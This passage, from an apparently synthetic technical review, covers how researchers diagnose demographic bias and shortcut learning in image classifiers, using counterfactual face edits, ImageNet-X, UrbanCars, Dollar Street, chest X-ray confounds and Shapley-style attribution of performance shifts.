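| Llama 3.2 90B | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in each column of 18 tests. The ten race effects are therefore hard to attribute to chance, though most come from Llama, and the three gender effects are weak evidence. GPT-5 almost always associated certain faces with higher incomes in the first task, but its salary recommendations show little clear effect of race or gender. Two evaluators who each used only one of these tasks could reach opposite conclusions.

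The tests also overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat each combination of photograph and biography as a separate observation even though the same edited face appears with all 50 biographies. If the editing program made one Black doctor look tired, that flaw would affect 50 recommendations, and the analysis would count them as 50 independent pieces of evidence.

Some gaps remained when the scene was held fixed, most clearly in the forced choices and in how Llama's outputs varied with race. Background differences therefore cannot fully explain the gaps in these models, although they may still enlarge or hide gaps in ordinary photographs.

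### Cropping and plain backgrounds

Removing the background is simpler than editing a person, and it avoids the flaws of an image generator. An evaluator can crop each photograph to the face or replace the surroundings with white. This removes background details such as kitchens and whiteboards, so nobody needs to list them.

Cropped photographs still show different people, and hair, expression, lighting and camera quality may differ between groups. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by combining white backgrounds with generated faces that started from the same seed. A plain background can also limit the labels a classifier returns. Joo and Kärkkäinen point out that an earlier audit of commercial services used headshots on white, so the services returned few comparable labels.

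Smith and colleagues object that bias measured on cropped faces poorly predicts bias in natural scenes. The criticism is fair if the classifier's response to gender depends on the setting, as in the earlier example of a classifier that favoured men more in offices than in kitchens.

An evaluator can crop counterfactual pairs to test whether the setting affects a model's answers. Chen and colleagues cropped photographs at three distances, using the same frame for every version of a photograph. Cropping changed some individual answers and the size of some racial gaps, but the gaps generally kept the same direction. The models' response to the faces therefore did not depend on seeing the whole scene.

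### What else the edits changed

| Work | What the edit changes | What it holds fixed | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo and Kärkkäinen | Facial skin | Hair, clothes, background | Make-up or stubble |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Skin colour, hair length and gender of a generated face | Other features, approximately | Beards, earrings |
| Liang and colleagues | Race and gender of a generated face | White background | Other facial features |
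| Lui and colleagues | The whole person | Generated background | Clothes, apparent gender |
| Smith and colleagues | Everything in a rectangle around the person | The scene outside it | Clothes, objects being held |
| Chen and colleagues | The face, and hair if necessary | Clothes, pose and background, approximately | Expression, faint changes elsewhere |

Narrow edits leave fewer alternative explanations for a change in the classifier's output, but they also omit more of what people may mean by gender or race. Joo and Kärkkäinen's method, for example, cannot detect whether a classifier responds to hair. Whether that is a fault depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

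**Stereotypes in the editing program.** Editing programs can change people in ways that depend on their race, without being asked to. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three recent programs 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as showing the person as a doctor or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned skin colour. According to two chatbots used as judges, 62 to 71% of the 5,040 results had lighter skin than the original. The rate was 72 to 75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for those of White people.

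Human raters saw the same racial pattern as the chatbots but a smaller change. For the same images from one program, the chatbots' average score was 3.64 and the human raters' was 3.22, where 3 meant no change. Describing the person's visible features in the instruction reduced unwanted racial change. In one program, it lowered the score for this change by 1.48 points on a five-point scale for Black people.

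Unwanted skin lightening confounds a counterfactual pair only if the editing program lightens one version more than the other. If it lightens a Black person's skin equally in the male and female versions, the difference between them still reflects gender, though for a lighter-skinned person. This is a reason to edit both images, as Smith and colleagues and Chen and colleagues did, rather than compare an edited image with an untouched original.

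An evaluator can also filter out edits with visible side effects, as Hirota and colleagues did for changes to objects and colours. These filters again cover only features that someone thought to check.

In FOCUS, the average difference between versions of a photograph was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it, so the editing program had slightly changed the background, which was meant to stay fixed. A person might not notice, but Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers can use patterns too faint for people to see. Pasting the edited face back into the original photograph, as Joo and Kärkkäinen did, would keep the background identical.

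Chen and colleagues repeated the second task with images from another program, OpenAI's gpt-5-image, using two photographs per occupation. For three of the six combinations of model and question, the gender gap had the same direction with both programs' images in only half of the occupations, which is no better than chance. With so few photographs, the mismatch could be random or reflect a real difference between the programs. Either way, the results give little support to any claim about the direction of the gap in a particular occupation.

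A more direct control, adapted from Mixed-Same, would be to edit each person into two different people of the same gender, such as two men, and measure how much the output changes between the two edits. A change between genders would be evidence of a response to gender only if it were larger or more consistent than this same-gender change.

If an edit puts a woman's face on a man's body, a classifier may respond to the mismatch or judge gender from the body. Smith and colleagues replaced only the faces in COCO photographs, and CLIP recognised the intended gender in 67.9% of the results, compared with 95.5% for GenSynth. In FOCUS, where the faces are clearly visible, GPT-4o recognised the intended gender in every sampled image.

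Chen and colleagues looked for a mismatch effect by splitting their images according to whether the face matched the original person's gender. On their measure, the average salary answer was 12.9% higher for men than for women overall, 11.2% higher among matched faces and 14.8% higher among mismatched ones. The matched result is less reassuring than it seems, because all the women in that group came from photographs of women and all the men from photographs of men, so the two genders no longer shared the same scenes. Calculating the gap separately for photographs that originally showed women and those that originally showed men would be better, because it would keep every pair together.

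The edits also changed some facial expressions. One automatic check classified 12.1% of the faces as having a different expression from most other versions of the same photograph. Excluding those faces hardly changed which groups the models favored when choosing whom to ask for directions (correlation 0.94).

FOCUS has only 48 original photographs, so Chen and colleagues repeatedly resampled them to test how much the small number mattered. In the forced choices, the gender effect remained distinguishable from zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question, and the race effect in 10. In the single-image task, the average gender gap remained distinguishable from zero in only 1 of 8 combinations, and the race gap in 4.

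The researchers also report that the Jensen-Shannon divergence was distinguishable from zero in all eight. That result is weak evidence, because the divergence cannot be negative and is almost always above zero in a finite sample, even if a model ignores gender. The forced choices are therefore their strongest evidence on gender.

The effect of changing the person can differ by scene. In FOCUS, the salary gaps varied between occupations and sometimes reversed direction. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average. The average also depends on the mix of scenes the evaluator chose, even though the two images in each pair share a scene.

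The number of scenes also limits how small a gap an evaluator can detect. Suppose the difference between the male and female versions has a standard deviation of 10 points across scenes. With eight photographs of an occupation, the average difference has a standard error of 10/√8, or about 3.5 points, and must exceed roughly 8 points to be statistically significant. With 100 photographs, it must exceed only about 2 points.

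## What distribution shift research shows about the causes of errors

An evaluator who edits photographs starts with a possible cause of error to test. Researchers who study distribution shift often start instead with the images a classifier gets wrong and look for what they have in common. This can uncover causes that nobody had thought to test. But the misclassified images usually share several features, some of which may not have caused the errors.

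### Sixteen factors in ImageNet-X

Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, had people annotate the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use to test classifiers on ImageNet. For each class, the team picked three typical photographs, the ones that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. Annotators compared every photograph with the three for its class and ticked any of sixteen ways in which it differed:

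- Position and visibility: pose or location, partial view, an object in the way, a person in the way, another prominent object
- Size and lighting: smaller, larger, brighter, darker
- The object itself: colour, shape, texture, pattern, subcategory (such as a different breed)
- The rest of the image: background, style (such as a sketch)

Annotators also described the main difference in words, which the researchers used to pick one main factor per photograph. They then calculated

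error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

A factor's error ratio is its share of the errors divided by its share of all images. One vision transformer, a common type of network, was 84% accurate overall. Its error ratios for texture, blocked objects and subcategory were between 2.02 and 2.11, so it misclassified about a third of the images with each of these factors.

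Researchers compared 209 models and found that most had difficulty with much the same factors: subcategory, texture, blocked objects, multiple objects and shape. Background was among the factors that models handled well.

The low error ratio for background shows that the ordinary variety of backgrounds in ImageNet causes few extra errors, but not how a classifier would do on backgrounds that are rare for the class. Annotators ticked "background" for 71% of the photographs, and a dog on a different lawn counts as a new background even though the lawn still suggests a dog. The low ratio therefore doesn't necessarily contradict ImageNet-9, where changing the background clearly lowered accuracy.

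A factor with a high error ratio can also account for few of the errors. Texture was the main factor in 283 photographs, or about 0.6%, so a ratio of 2.1 accounts for only about 1.3% of the errors. Background was the main factor in about 30% of photographs, which would contain 27% of the errors even with a ratio of 0.9.

Some of the errors may come from wrong labels rather than from the models. Idrissi and colleagues found that ImageNet's labels were least reliable for the same factors that were hard for models. Unusual texture, for example, may be associated with errors partly because oddly textured objects are mislabelled more often.

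The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 many times, varying only how they altered the training images. Random colour changes made the model more robust to colour and brightness but apparently more sensitive to pose. Part of the apparent increase could arise because sensitivity to pose is measured as the error rate on pose images divided by the overall error rate. Suppose colour is the main factor in half the images and pose in the other half, and the model gets 20% of each wrong. If the new training halves the errors on the colour images, the overall error rate falls to 15%. The ratio for pose then rises from 1 to 1.33, although the model still gets 20% of the pose images wrong.

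### Fixing one shortcut at a time

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence that fixing one problem can worsen another. Its UrbanCars dataset consists of cars pasted onto scenes, with a second object beside each car. The classifier had to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In the training images, 95% of the urban cars had an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% had an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appeared with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. Within each type of car, the background and the object were independent, and in the test images neither one predicted the type of car.

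The researchers tried several remedies, such as removing training images until each type of car appeared equally often with each version of a cue. The table shows accuracy on images with the same mix as the training set, and how it changed when one or both cues were unusual for the car.

| Training data | Accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.6% | −15.3 points | −11.2 points | −69.2 points |
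| Balanced by background | 92.6% | +1.3 points | −36.4 points | −35.8 points |
| Balanced by object | 93.1% | −60.2 points | +2.5 points | −62.4 points |
| Balanced by both | 71.1% | −4.7 points | −0.3 points | −6.3 points |

Balancing by background solved the background problem but more than tripled the accuracy loss from an unusual object. Balancing by object made the background problem almost four times as large. Balancing by both avoided both increases but greatly reduced overall accuracy.

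Balancing a dataset by discarding images can remove most of it. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* lists 4,000 training images for each of two types of car. Only 10 of each 4,000 (0.25%) have both an unusual background and an unusual object. Cutting all eight combinations of car type, background and object to 10 images each would leave 80 of the 8,000 images.

Balancing by background alone would leave 800 images, and this shortage might also be part of the reason the object problem grew. However, Li and colleagues also tried worst-group training, which discards no images and which Sagawa and colleagues had used on Waterbirds. With labels only for the background, it increased the loss from an unusual object to 26.9 points, about 2.4 times the loss under ordinary training.

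Li and colleagues interpret these results as increased reliance on the remaining shortcut. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that the same pattern can appear without any such increase. In Alavi's simplified linear model, each cue has a fixed strength. The classifier is right if the cues that favour the correct label outweigh those against it. Suppose the car's shape has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5. For a car with its usual background but an unusual object, the total is

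2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5

and the classifier is right. If new training makes it ignore the background, the total becomes

2 − 2.5 = −0.5

and it is wrong. The object counts for no more than before, but the background no longer makes up for it.

When both cues are unusual, the total rises from −3.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst combination. The UrbanCars results fit this, since accuracy with both cues unusual was 28.4% after ordinary training, 56.8% after balancing by background and 30.7% after balancing by object. A developer also doesn't have to remove every shortcut, because the classifier gets every combination right once the shape outweighs all the remaining cues together.

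In Alavi's simulations, the theory predicted the direction of 99.4% of the changes in accuracy, and deep networks showed the same general pattern. The theory assumes that training removes a cue completely. When half the training images were edited to remove the cue, only 35% of the predicted declines occurred. How shortcuts interact in larger models is less clear. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, lists their interaction as an open question.

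A partial fix can make a classifier less fair by helping one group and harming another. If women appeared more often with unusual objects and men with unusual backgrounds, balancing the training data by background alone could create a gap in their error rates. Balancing test photographs by one factor can also create a gap, as in the whiteboard example, so a wider gap is not a sign that the balancing failed.

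### A watermark nobody had listed

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many of the training photographs of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters, and maps of the image regions that affected a ResNet-50's answer highlighted the watermark. None of the test photographs of cartons had it. The researchers attribute the model's low accuracy on cartons, 48% compared with 76% overall, to this difference.

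The researchers then tested the suspected cause by adding a similar watermark to every test photograph. The ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Three CLIP models' accuracy on cartons also rose, by 12 to 16 points. An evaluator listing likely cues in advance would probably not have thought of carton factories' watermarks, which illustrates the problem with incomplete lists. However, researchers can sometimes discover such a cue and then test it.

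The evidence that remedies for one shortcut worsen others is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. In one ImageNet comparison, training on altered backgrounds increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 36 percentage points. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so this increase amounts to three photographs.

### Household objects and income

Differences in accuracy between groups can also reflect differences in their images. Dollar Street is a collection of about 38,000 photographs of household objects from 54 countries, labeled with each household's income. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) used it to compare the accuracy of six recognition systems across incomes. It attributed the differences to objects in poorer households looking different and being kept in different places. For example, a home without a bathroom has to keep its toothbrushes somewhere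 else.

*Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation by annotating about 14,000 of the photographs with the ImageNet-X factors. It counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's first five guesses. CLIP's accuracy was 25.7% lower for low-income households than for high-income ones. Accuracy dropped about three times as much for the types of object that differed most between incomes as for those that differed least.

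Annotators marked texture as unusual in 10.2% of low-income photographs and 2.0% of high-income ones. Unusual texture was also the factor most strongly associated with CLIP's errors on low-income photographs. It was 2.7 times as common among those errors as among low-income photographs overall, so about 28% of the errors were on photographs with unusual texture. Background mattered most for a few types of object, such as showers and bathrooms in Africa.

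Texture still can't explain most of the income gap. Even if CLIP got every one of those low-income photographs wrong, and would otherwise have got them all right, this would lower accuracy by 10.2 points, less than half of the gap.

Gustafson and colleagues also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture. On low-income photographs with unusual texture, accuracy was 25.2% for the ordinary model and 29.3% for the other. This is better evidence of a cause than the association alone, because the models were trained differently. But these photographs make up only about a tenth of the low-income group, so the improvement adds only about 0.4 points to the group's accuracy. There were at most about 390 of them, so the gain is at most about 16 more photographs classified correctly.

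The factor labels have two other weaknesses. First, the researchers chose the typical photographs by a classifier's confidence, so "unusual texture" partly means "unlike the photographs that a classifier labels confidently", and an association with errors is unsurprising. Second, annotators disputed the original label of 18.1% of the photographs, so some of CLIP's "errors" may have been reasonable answers. For example, sofas in Africa had one of the strongest associations between texture and errors, but sofas were also among the most disputed objects. When other annotators reviewed the disputed photographs of sofas, 77.8% of their judgements rejected the label.

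Annotators from the region where a photograph was taken disputed labels about as often as annotators from elsewhere (49.1% versus 46.8%). This suggests that regional differences in what counts as a sofa are not the main problem. Wrong labels could still be more common for poorer households.

### X-ray settings and race

In medical imaging, the machine's settings may differ between groups. The most concerning error is underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as wrongly declaring a patient healthy. A patient who needs treatment may then not get it.

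Classifiers can also recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, which doctors cannot do. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* tested several possible explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 55%, while image models scored 92 to 99% even among patients with similar body-mass indexes. For mammograms, age and tissue density together scored 61%, compared with 81% for the image model. These results make the tested explanations unlikely, but the models could be using something the researchers did not measure.

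One candidate is the direction of the X-ray beam. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that the best chest X-rays are taken with the patient standing and the beam passing from back to front. A front-to-back beam makes the heart look larger. In the data from *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 75.9% of White patients' X-rays and 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays were taken front to back.

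The same work found that the predicted probability that a patient was Black was higher when the collarbones appeared lower relative to the lungs. Collarbones often appear above the lungs in front-to-back X-rays from portable machines, so this apparent anatomical difference may partly reflect how staff took the X-ray.

However, the beam's direction explains little by itself. By the formula used earlier for kitchens and offices, it would separate Black from White patients with an AUC of only

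1/2 + 1/2 × (0.759 − 0.689) = 53.5%

If a model's underdiagnosis rate differed by 10 points between the two beam directions, the racial difference in how often each direction is used would produce a gap of only 0.7 points. Image acquisition involves many other settings, which could add to this gap.

*RadDiff* (2026) describes differences between sets of X-rays in words. It examines X-rays that a classifier had confidently identified as showing White or Asian patients, looking for cues that might explain why the model underdiagnosed Asian patients more often. It compares the result to a 2024 study by Lotter, which it summarizes as finding that acquisition factors can make patients of some races look less abnormal, so that models learn shortcuts and overlook disease. *RadDiff* concludes that non-biological confounders largely drive the recognition of race. Comparing images can suggest such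 confounders, but to show that they drive the predictions, researchers would have to change the acquisition settings and see whether the predictions change.

### Dividing a gap among several causes

When several conditions differ at once, an evaluator may want to know how much each contributes to the change in a model's performance. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The analysis starts from a causal graph, which shows which variables influence which. It then estimates how the model would perform if only some parts of the graph changed from the source data to the target data. Each part's contribution is the change in performance from adding it to the parts already changed, averaged over every possible order.

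In an invented example, photographs of men are the source and photographs of women are the target. A classifier gets 10% of bright office photographs wrong, 20% of dark office ones, 20% of bright kitchen ones and 50% of dark kitchen ones. Of the men's photographs, 20% were taken in kitchens and 10% are dark, compared with 80% and 50% of the women's. Within each group, lighting is independent of the room.

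| What changes to the women's figures | Error rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | – |
| Room only | 20.6% | 7.2 points |
| Lighting only | 19.0% | 5.6 points |
| Both | 31.0% | 17.6 points |

The room adds 7.2 points if it changes first and 17.6 − 5.6 = 12.0 points if it changes second, so its share is the average, 9.6 points. Lighting's share is the average of 5.6 and 10.4, or 8.0 points. Together, the shares add up to the full 17.6-point gap. Changing each factor alone would explain only 12.8 points, because dark kitchens are especially hard.

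The result depends on the variables in the graph. If every dark photograph were also blurred, and only the blur caused errors, the method would still assign 8 points to lighting unless someone had recorded blur. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that the graph is known and includes every variable. They also show that reversing an arrow can change the result, and that data alone generally cannot determine an arrow's direction.

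When the graph is right, the method works fairly well. In one test, the researchers generated faces from a known graph with variables such as age, baldness and glasses, then changed between one and six parts of it. The method used a gender classifier's errors to identify roughly 90% of the changed parts.

Researchers removed some older patients from a set of training data, then trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care in the Midwestern United States and tested it in the South. A method for explaining the loss in performance attributed 29.5% of it to age. Adding older patients to the training data then reduced the loss by 36.6%, which supports the attribution.

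The method is much less informative for photographs without annotations. Zhang and colleagues applied it to tissue images from five hospitals, treating each image as a single variable. It attributed most of the loss in accuracy to changes in the images rather than in how the images related to the diagnosis, but it could not identify which features of the images were responsible.

### A three-part division

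Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, need no causal graph. They compare the source and target on the kinds of cases that both contain, which they call the shared distribution. The increase in errors then has three parts:

1. The target contains more of the familiar cases that were already hard.
2. The model makes more errors on the same kind of case.
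3. The target contains cases that were rare or absent in the source.

Suppose half the source photographs are in offices and half in kitchens, with error rates of 10% and 20%. Half the target photographs are in kitchens and half in gardens, with error rates of 26% and 40%. Only kitchens are shared. The error rate rises from 15% to 33%, and the 18 points divide as follows:

- Harder familiar cases: 20 − 15 = 5 points
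- Same kind of case, more errors: 26 − 20 = 6 points
- Unfamiliar cases: 33 − 26 = 7 points

If the source photographs show men and the target photographs show women, the middle part includes the effects of unrecorded differences between the kitchens as well as any direct effect of gender. It looks like a direct effect alone because it compares women and men in kitchens.

Cai and colleagues demonstrate this with census data. They trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia, leaving out education, and tested it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, and their method attributed much of the loss to people with the same recorded characteristics having different chances of employment in the two states. When the researchers added education, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, so the apparent difference between the states came largely from the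 missing variable.

The division can still help a developer choose a remedy. When the training data included only people up to age 25, most of the loss came from unfamiliar cases, and collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, more of the loss came from familiar cases, and reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

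### Testing a suspected cause

These studies support the claim that differences in error between groups can vary with the conditions in which people took the images. A factor that annotators marked more often among the errors did not necessarily cause them. The evidence is most convincing where researchers then changed the factor, as with the watermark and the older patients.

Alavi combines the two steps in a partly automatic method. A program compares images that the model gets wrong, or is unsure about, with those it classifies most confidently. A language model uses the differences to suggest possible causes, such as a type of background. The method then adds or removes each suspected cue in the images and measures how much the classifier's output changes. It compares this change with the effect of a placebo edit, such as swapping in another background of the same type. Mixed-Same in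 ImageNet-9 uses the same precaution.

When given exact edits to choose from, the method did better on Waterbirds and UrbanCars than methods that needed labels for the shortcuts. When it generated the edits itself, it improved on ordinary training in five of six tests but did worse than with exact edits.

Training on a flawed edit can seriously reduce a model's accuracy. In one of Alavi's simulations with noiseless data, a single edit among 1,000 that accidentally changed the object itself reduced accuracy on the worst combination to zero, though standard limits on how closely the model fits its training data made the model more tolerant of such errors.

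The method can test only the causes that it generates or its user supplies. Alavi also shows that more data of the same kind would not remove this limit, because two causal explanations can fit exactly the same images and labels but predict opposite results when a cue changes.
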